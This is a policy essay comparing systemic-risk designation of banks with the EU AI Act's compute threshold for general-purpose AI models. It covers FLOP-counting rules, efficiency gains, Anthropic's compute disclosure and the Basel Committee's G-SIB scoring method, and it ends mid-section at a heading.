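# Designating AI models as systemic risks: lessons from financial regulation

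## What systemic designation is and why AI law uses it

Systemic designation is the legal classification of a few firms or products whose problems could hurt far more people than their own customers and owners. It brings duties that the rest of the industry does not have. A legislature or regulator can designate through a rule that applies automatically, such as a threshold for a bank's assets, or through an official decision about one named company. Financial regulators developed most of the rules and procedures for designation after the 2008 crisis. The European Union then used the word "systemic" for the most capable AI models in its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence published in 2024 and amended in 2026. California and New York have since passed laws that put extra duties on the developers of such models.

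### Why regulators single out firms

When a bank goes bankrupt, its rivals may fail too, whereas a furniture maker's rivals usually gain from its bankruptcy. *Identifying and Regulating Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (Elliott and Litan, 2011), a policy brief for the US regulators who had to choose the first firms to designate, describes several ways one failure spreads.

The most direct route is debt. Financial firms run mostly on borrowed money and have little capital of their own. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $5 of capital, and the collapse of another firm costs it $3. It is still solvent, with $2 of capital left. But if it has to keep capital at 5% of assets, $2 can support only $40 of assets, so the bank must sell or call in the other $57 unless someone supplies new capital. Its borrowers lose their credit through no fault of their own. If many banks do this at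 once, credit shrinks across the whole economy.

Panic can spread between firms that owe each other nothing. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, creditors turned on other investment banks mainly because those banks resembled Lehman, and much less because the banks stood to lose money on it. Lehman's short-term debt was also held by the Reserve Fund, a medium-sized money market fund of the kind many savers treat as a bank account. Losses on that debt threatened to leave the fund's investors with less than 100 cents on the dollar, and the US government, fearing a run on all money market funds, guaranteed them. Size was a poor guide to the harm the fund's losses could cause, as it is for State Street and BNY Mellon, which hold securities for so many other institutions that the failure of either would do much more damage than its balance sheet suggests.

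Elliott and Litan support the focus on individual firms by comparing the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s with the crisis of 2008. Well over half of the savings and loan industry eventually went out of business, yet that crisis cost far less than the one of 2008. They attribute the difference mainly to the savings and loans being small and having few deep links to the rest of the system. This is only one comparison, and 2008 also brought the collapse of a huge credit-fuelled housing bubble, which they treat as a separate source of systemic risk. Still, the comparison shows why the number of failed firms is not enough to judge how much damage a crisis will do.

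A firm deciding how much to borrow has little reason to consider the losses its failure would impose on others. Designation is meant to make it take those losses into account. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules to every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets and let the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, decide which other financial firms to designate. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, publishes a yearly list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), chosen from the world's largest banks using a score that combines several indicators.

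Under the requirements described in the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a listed bank must hold a larger capital buffer, meaning more shareholders' money to absorb losses before creditors do. It must have enough debt that regulators can cancel or convert into shares if the bank fails. It must also plan for its own orderly failure, and senior regulators review whether the plan would work. Supervisors also expect more of its risk management, data and internal controls. The November 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Yicai's *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (2026), a Chinese news report. The extra buffer for the five Chinese banks on it ranges from 1.0% of risk-weighted assets for Bank of Communications to 2.0% for Industrial and Commercial Bank of China.

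Capital makes a failure less likely, and planning makes it less damaging. Both duties assume that failure is the thing to fear.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The approaches differ because lawmakers can judge a program that screens job applicants by its use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. It can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

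To separate the few models that worried legislators from the rest, the Act relies heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers over and over until its outputs improve. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk the regulator cares about. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* reports that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred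 times more, the law presumes that the model has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic-risk model, unless its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, shows otherwise.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, from development through to use. They must also record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

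A code of practice from July 2025 adds detail to these broad instructions. It names four risks that providers must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary. Providers can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but this helps them less than a presumption of compliance would. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) says that providers who follow the code gain that presumption, but Article 55 gives it only to those who follow official European standards. The European Parliament's researchers found in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

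The Commission could not punish a breach of these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

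### Two meanings of systemic risk

EU financial law defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Scholars put more weight on the mechanism. Hacker and colleagues, who call the financial concept well defined, cite the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, who describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Elliott and Litan, writing closer to the time when regulators had to apply the term, saw "little consensus" about it. Their working definition was events in the financial sector whose combined consequences are large enough to contribute to a substantial decline in real economic activity. These definitions differ in detail, but all of them concern the breakdown of a system.

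Article 3 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it affects health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on the model and sell the results.

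The harm comes mainly from models that work, whereas a bank endangers others when it can no longer pay what it owes. A model that can find security flaws, for example, becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding them. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage at the front of the EU AI Act, states that systemic risks grow with a model's capability and reach. Its examples include easier access to weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and disinformation. Others are closer to failure, such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. The last example, a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city or field of activity, is the closest to contagion. The recital doesn't mention a provider going bankrupt or a model suddenly becoming unavailable, although "disruptions of critical sectors" might cover these.

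Hacker and colleagues think the legislators made a conceptual mistake by tying the definition of systemic risk to the abilities of single models, because decades of finance research have traced such risk to interactions between components. They also object to the word "specific" in the definition. On the reading they consider most faithful to the Act, a danger is systemic only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse than older models do, so even a grave danger does not count if old and new models pose it equally. Their example is software that produces fake nude images of real people, which does not need a frontier model.

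The objection about vocabulary seems right. The Act's treatment of these models resembles rules for hazardous products more than bank supervision. But the extra duties may still apply to the right models. Hacker and colleagues accept that a legislature may limit such duties to some models for practical reasons: to spare small companies, to set a clear threshold, or to focus a regulator's limited staff where trouble is most likely. They object that the Act presents this choice as a fact about where systemic risk can arise.

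The difference between the two meanings determines which lessons from financial regulation are useful for AI. The lessons about measurement still apply, because regulators of banks and of AI models both use a number they can observe to infer a danger they cannot. In both cases, the number can go out of date or give companies a reason to manipulate it. The lessons about procedure also apply, since any company needs notice, reasons and a chance to respond, whether it is a bank or an AI developer. The same is true of the lessons about court review.

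Contagion is much more doubtful. AI models do not owe one another money, and the misuse of one does not make another insolvent. The Lehman kind of contagion, where firms suffer because they are alike, may be a closer parallel. Hacker and colleagues describe how models with similar training data or designs could fail in the same way at the same time, and how one widely adopted model could repeat the same error in hiring, lending and content moderation. But the four duties in Article 55 apply to a provider's own model, and a provider can see only part of what happens when many companies' models interact.

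Of the duties imposed on systemically important banks, capital buffers transfer least well to AI. A bank's capital absorbs losses that would otherwise pass to its creditors. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the provider's reserves might pay compensation afterwards, but they would not stop the harm from spreading. The requirement for better internal risk management is the least well-known of the financial duties, but it has the clearest counterpart in AI law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risk, and must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power.

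### Two ways to be wrong

Any designation can make two errors. Over-inclusion puts a harmless firm or model under the extra duties. Under-inclusion leaves a dangerous one out.

In finance, the designated firm bears the initial cost of over-inclusion, then passes some of it to customers, employees and shareholders. Elliott and Litan add harms that are easier to miss. Creditors may take the label as a promise of rescue and stop caring how much risk the firm takes. Regulators may treat different firms the same way until the firms become similar, and so vulnerable to the same shock. Firms just below the designation threshold may also distort their business to stay below it. Under-inclusion harms the public and safer competitors, who lose business to a firm that escapes the rules.

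Designation under the AI Act carries no implied promise of rescue, so that problem does not arise. The others have rough equivalents. A provider whose model is designated without good reason pays for unnecessary evaluations and security, and the AI Office spends time on the model that could have gone elsewhere. If the Office misses a dangerous model, the people harmed may never have used it or heard of its maker. Hacker and colleagues expect a compute threshold to lead to both errors, catching large models that few institutions rely on and missing small ones embedded in critical infrastructure.

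Designated companies are better able to complain than the future victims of a missed designation. A company knows that it has been designated, can work out the cost and can hire lawyers. Future victims do not know who they are, so most of the organised pressure on a regulator is to do less. Delay also does more harm in AI than in finance. Elliott and Litan were somewhat reassured by the thought that the FSOC would eventually notice a growing firm it had left out at first. This is less reassuring for a model that its provider has published for download, because a regulator that designates it later cannot recall the copies.

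How often each error occurs depends on what triggers designation, while who decides and who can object affect how quickly mistakes are corrected. The table compares the main regimes on these points. The EU entries follow the European Commission's texts of *Article 51* and *Article 52*, both as amended in July 2026. The scientific panel mentioned in the table is a group of independent experts.

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Extra duties | How to contest |
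|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, Dodd-Frank Act as passed in 2010 | $50 billion or more in assets | Congress, by statute | Closer supervision, more capital, limits on exposures and activities | No individual decision to contest; the bank can shrink |
| Other US financial firms | A judgement that the firm could threaten US financial stability | FSOC | Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards | Hearing before the FSOC, yearly review, federal court |
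| Global banks (G-SIBs) | Yearly score from several indicators | Financial Stability Board, with the Basel Committee and national authorities | Capital buffer, loss-absorbing debt, failure planning, stricter supervision | No formal appeal against the list; the bank can lower its next score |
| EU AI Act, by presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Automatic; the provider notifies the Commission, which rules on any objection | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Arguments submitted with the notification; EU courts |
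| EU AI Act, by decision | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel | The same four duties | Request for reassessment after six months, with new reasons; EU courts |
| California and New York | Training compute, with heavier duties for larger developers | No designating authority; developers apply the law to themselves | Published safety framework, incident reporting | No designation to contest; a developer can dispute coverage if the state takes it to court |

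## The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold

The AI Act defines a systemic-risk model by its capabilities, but in practice a model usually comes under the extra duties because of how much compute its provider used to train it. The debate over the 10^25 FLOP threshold is about how well training compute predicts capability, and whether it still predicts it as well as it did when legislators chose the number in 2023.

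### From capability to a number

Under Article 3(65), only a model with "high-impact capabilities" can pose a systemic risk. Article 3(64) defines these relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of ability. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to enforce it, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

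Article 51 of the AI Act uses these definitions to classify general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies under paragraph 1 if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission designates it as equivalent using the criteria in Annex XIII. Under paragraph 2, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

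Under paragraph 3, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council. The paragraph gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require a change, so legislators foresaw the main way the compute threshold could become outdated.

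Under the Act, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP already counts as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission had not yet specified the tools for measuring this when it wrote the guidelines. Until it adopts a delegated act, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model reaches the compute threshold or is a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider of a very capable model trained with little compute could therefore have all four additional duties but no duty to notify the Commission.

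The Act thus uses an absolute threshold as a proxy for a relative one, and the two can diverge. If companies spend more on training, models that are nowhere near the frontier will exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above it by the end of 2028. If companies learn to train more efficiently, a model could match the best models and stay below the threshold.

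### What counts as training compute

A provider must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. The European Commission reasons that companies plan such runs and reserve the computers well in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether a model will exceed the threshold. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total while the model is in development or use. Any later training by the same provider counts toward the total, because the Commission treats it as part of the same model's life.

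In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous dataset. Post-training then makes it more useful through fine-tuning on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply this rule as follows.

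| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the provider throws away |
| Training existing models whose weights the provider builds into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
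| Experiments that improve the model only through what staff learn from them | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find those 10. The same reasoning suggests that a model's attempts during reinforcement learning should count, including failed ones, although the guidelines' annex does not list them.

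The exclusion for distillation probably matters most. In distillation, a company trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent". If the parent's outputs are private training data, the company counts the compute used to generate them but not the compute used to train the parent. The small model can therefore acquire abilities that took far more compute to develop than the company counts.

The guidelines describe two ways to do the sum. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, the sum is:

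200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

The other method starts from the design of the model. For many large language models, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. About two are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

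Two older models show how the formula works. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold. Because Meta released the model before August 2025, the Act gives it until August 2027 to comply.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. About 37 billion are active at a time, and only those do any arithmetic:

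6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, which would put V3 well over the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet it did better on most benchmarks in a comparison by DeepSeek, which had an interest in that result. Even so, compute was already a poor way to rank these two models in 2024. The law presumes that the Llama model has high-impact capabilities but presumes nothing about V3.

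Small errors wouldn't move either estimate across the threshold, but they could for other models. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is just over the threshold.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. When a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds that threshold, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

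The Commission set the indicator at a third of the original model's training compute because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number would have made it easier to modify small models without becoming a provider. But a proportion is oddly permissive for very large models. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could modify it with 10^25 FLOP, the systemic-risk threshold for a completely new model, without reaching the indicator.

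The limit is stricter for a company that neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model of Llama's size, this is roughly a quarter of the limit for a company that has the compute figure.

When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the indicator and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". The bigger weakness is that a modification's danger may have little to do with how much compute it uses. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet it may change the risk far more than using much more compute to teach the model another language.

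### The case for counting compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can estimate a training run's compute from its plans, before there is a model to test. The regulator then has weeks or months to prepare, which matters most when the provider intends to release the model for download.

The European Commission points out that compute is also fairly easy for providers to estimate, and that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. A capability test requires more choices: which tasks to include, how hard to try to get the best performance out of the model, and what score is high enough. A provider that dislikes the outcome can dispute each one. Once the parties agree on how to count compute, there is much less to dispute.

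Over a wide enough range, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls training compute a useful proxy for capabilities. The threshold mainly has to separate a few dozen serious candidates from the thousands of models that no one needs to evaluate for weapons risks, and it can do that without ranking Llama and DeepSeek-V3 correctly.

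*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends a limited use of compute, as a trigger for further scrutiny such as evaluations and risk assessments, whose results can then inform which safeguards are appropriate. The paper also recommends that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other metrics as technology and markets change. The AI Act follows much of this advice, since a provider above the threshold must find out what risks its model poses before it can reduce them. But the Act goes beyond triggering scrutiny, because the duties to report serious incidents and protect the model from attack apply at once, even if the evaluations find nothing alarming.

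### What the count misses

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, was much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds relied on people being able to predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

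Hooker's criticism is a strong objection to treating 10^25 as the point where models become dangerous. It is weaker against using the number to decide which models deserve a closer look, because some false alarms are acceptable in an initial screening. But the screening would fail if a growing number of dangerous models fell below the line, which could happen in several ways.

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency, including better designs, data and training methods, let a company reach the same capability with less compute. Providers do not have to count the compute used in the research behind these improvements, even if it was large, when the research helped the model only through what staff learned from it.

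Compute spent on reinforcement learning counts towards the total, but an operation spent there may not add the same amount of ability as one spent on pre-training. Two models with equal totals can therefore differ a great deal in ability if their providers divided the compute differently. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The timing suggests that the new methods helped but doesn't prove it, since companies were changing many other things in the same period.

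The threshold does not count compute spent when people use a model. For each token it generates, a model performs about two operations per active parameter, which is about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3. A reasoning model of that size uses about a hundred times as much compute to generate 100,000 tokens on a hard problem as it does to generate 1,000, and it may solve problems that it could not solve in the shorter attempt. Its training compute is the same in both cases. Training compute is therefore a poor indicator of what someone with a large budget can get out of a model after its release.

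Changing the counting rules would not easily close this last gap. A provider cannot know before training how much compute its future customers will use. The law could count what the provider expects to sell, but that would measure commercial success as well as ability and lose much of the early warning that makes compute an attractive threshold.

### Efficiency gains since 2023

Researchers need to compare models from different years to judge how quickly gains in algorithmic efficiency erode a fixed threshold, but companies stop reporting results on old benchmarks once most models do well on them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models that had not been tested on the same ones. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

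At that rate, a level of ability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would take one sixth as much a year later and 1/216 as much, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, by late 2026. That is below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold at which the AI Office starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

The calculation is only an illustration, since progress is unlikely to have been equally fast for every ability. The estimate also depends on the starting point. If the first company to reach some level of ability used more compute than it needed, the next one will seem to have made a large gain in efficiency. Comparing Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek-V3 implies an elevenfold gain in five months, but that is partly because Meta had chosen a less efficient design that uses every parameter for every token. Later models may also have needed less compute partly because they learned from the outputs of models trained with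 more, and a company starting from nothing would not have been able to train with so little. But even if the true rate were threefold a year, the figure for late 2026 would be about 4 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

Whether this is a failure depends on which models the threshold should cover. Article 3(64) is about the most advanced models, and a model with the abilities of 2023 is no longer one of them, so by that standard it is right that such a model can fall below the threshold. But a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous two years later, when many more companies can afford to train one like it. A compute threshold set to track the frontier cannot cover such models.

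### Anthropic's disclosure

Under the Act, it matters more whether today's best models are still above the threshold. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so most of the debate has relied on outside estimates. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed US safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He put the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

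Within a week, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, gave a very different picture of the company's own models. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them much less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he said these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

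In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. A figure for pre-training alone would have left out a stage that may have produced much of the recent progress. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26.

McCandlish's statement does not show that any frontier model falls below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fit the description and still be at five times the threshold, and Anthropic has not published totals for individual models. The statement does show that the margin is smaller than many people thought. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a company could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP about fifteen months later.

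It also weakens the claim that compute is hard to dispute. Sacks and McCandlish may have been describing different models, but their figures differ by a factor of at least ten, and outsiders could not check either one. Calculating compute is simple only with the provider's records. The Commission can now demand these records, but competitors, researchers and journalists cannot, so they would struggle to notice if a provider failed to make a required notification.

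The disclosure came during a discussion of a different measure, pre-training loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their models. Loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. It improves when a company finds a more efficient method, even if the company uses no more compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation organisation METR who considers loss a much better basis than compute alone for this reason.

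But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Training compute at least includes the computation used for reinforcement learning, whose effect loss misses entirely. Each measure misses something the other partly captures, which supports Heim and Koessler's advice to combine compute with other metrics.

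### Why the number is still 10^25

The threshold drew criticism before enforcement began. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that it reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

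The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act that July but didn't change Article 51, the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, or Annex XIII. It delays the rules for high-risk AI systems and bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also restates the Commission's power to amend the threshold. That power runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

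The Commission does not appear to have used the power since enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Its public activity has been about applying the rules to particular companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In November the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's advisory forum, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The review could provide evidence for a new threshold but does not commit the Commission to one.

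A change to the threshold would take effect slowly. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The act can take effect sooner only if both say they will not object. At sixfold annual progress, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by more than half in six months, so after a delay that long the new threshold would already be somewhat out of date.

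The Commission can change the counting rules more easily than the threshold, because they are in its own guidelines. If it told providers to count the compute used to train parent models in distillation, some models would move above 10^25 FLOP without a change to Article 51. This would be faster than a delegated act but easier to challenge, since the guidelines do not bind providers and the courts might read the Act differently.

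It is harder to decide which way the threshold should move. Those who worry about over-inclusion want to raise it so that the duties apply only to frontier models. Epoch AI concludes that any law based on training compute must either raise its threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. The AI Office may struggle to cope with that many. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics were already complaining in October about the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

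People who worry that the threshold will miss efficient models have reason to want a lower one, and Anthropic's disclosure strengthens their case. A tenfold increase to 10^26 would have removed most of the Claude models released in 2026 from the presumption, including some that advanced the frontier, though it might have looked modest to anyone who believed that leading models used 10^27. The Commission could still have designated those Claude models individually, but only after noticing them and making the case for each.

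## The scoring system for global banks and a possible scorecard for AI models

A regulator that judges AI models by one number will misclassify some of them wherever it sets the limit. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, chose to combine 13 measurements into a score for each bank rather than rely on size alone, which every large bank publishes. AI regulators could borrow parts of this method, but they lack most of the data it needs, and they would have to decide which kind of harm matters more.

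### How the Basel Committee scores a bank

The scoring method comes from *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook. The score measures the damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a careful bank can score higher than a reckless one.

Each year supervisors collect figures from a sample of banks. The sample includes the 75 largest in the world, the banks on the previous year's list and any that national supervisors add. The formula for each indicator is:

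indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The size indicator is total exposures, which is roughly everything a bank has lent, invested or promised to lend. At the end of 2024 the sample total was €112,282 billion, according to the Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank with exposures of about €3,370 billion would have 3% of the total and score 300 on this indicator.

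The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the final score. The table shows how an invented bank might score.

| Category | Indicators, with the bank's score on each | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 200 | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms 180; debts to other financial firms 150; securities the bank has issued 120 | 150 |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody 500; payments 200; underwriting 250; trading volume 150 | 300 |
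| Complexity | Derivatives traded off exchanges 60; hard-to-value assets 90; securities held for trading or sale 150 | 100 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims 260; foreign liabilities 240 | 250 |

Assets in custody are securities a bank holds for other investors. Underwriting means bringing new shares and bonds to market. The hard-to-value assets, which accountants call level 3, trade so rarely that the bank has to estimate their value itself.

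A category score is the plain average of its indicators, except in substitutability, where custody and payments count twice as much as underwriting and trading volume. The final score is the average of the five categories:

(200 + 150 + 300 + 100 + 250) ÷ 5 = 200

The cut-off is 130, so this bank is a G-SIB and must hold extra capital, which rises in steps with its score. If the roughly 75 banks in the sample all had equal scores, each would score about 133. Banks that reach the cut-off are therefore of about average or higher importance within a group of very large banks.

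Supervisors can override the result only in exceptional cases and with evidence that others can verify. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's capital requirement than to raise it, and the opposite is true for foreign authorities. The Committee's stated reason is that it sets minimum standards. The rule also makes it harder for a government to protect its own bank or to burden another country's.

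### Why size was not enough

The Committee still calls size a key measure. Rivals cannot quickly take over the business of a very large bank, and its failure is more likely to damage confidence in the whole system. But size alone misses custody banks like State Street and BNY Mellon. Suppose a custody bank scores 40 for size, 90 for interconnectedness, 500 for substitutability, 30 for complexity and 60 for cross-border activity. Its final score is 144, which makes it a G-SIB. If size were the only indicator, it would score 40, far below the cut-off.

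The Basel Committee also considered statistical models that estimate how much each bank adds to the risk of the whole system. It decided against them because they were at a very early stage and might not capture every way in which a bank matters, according to a footnote in a 2019 version of its *Global systemically important banks*. The Committee preferred a set of indicators, which it considered simpler and more robust than both the models and methods that use only a few indicators.

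In 2013 the Committee found that the substitutability category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody by more than it had intended. A few banks do most of the world's custody business, so one of them can hold a larger share of it than any bank holds of ordinary lending. The Committee therefore capped the category at 500 points.

The 2019 version gives the example of a hypothetical bank that has 2.5% of the sample's total exposures but looks after 20% of all assets in custody. Its substitutability score would be 837 without the cap. The cap lowers the bank's final score from 350 to 283, enough to move it down one step in its capital requirement.

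Because of the cap, the substitutability category, which makes up a fifth of the score, can add at most 100 points, and the cut-off for G-SIBs is 130. Even a bank that handled every payment in the world would need another 30 points from other categories to become a G-SIB, unless supervisors used their judgement to designate it. In the version of the scoring system that took effect in 2021, the Committee promised to look for another way of measuring substitutability so that it could remove the cap, but it still applied the cap in its 2025 assessment.

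### What equal weights do

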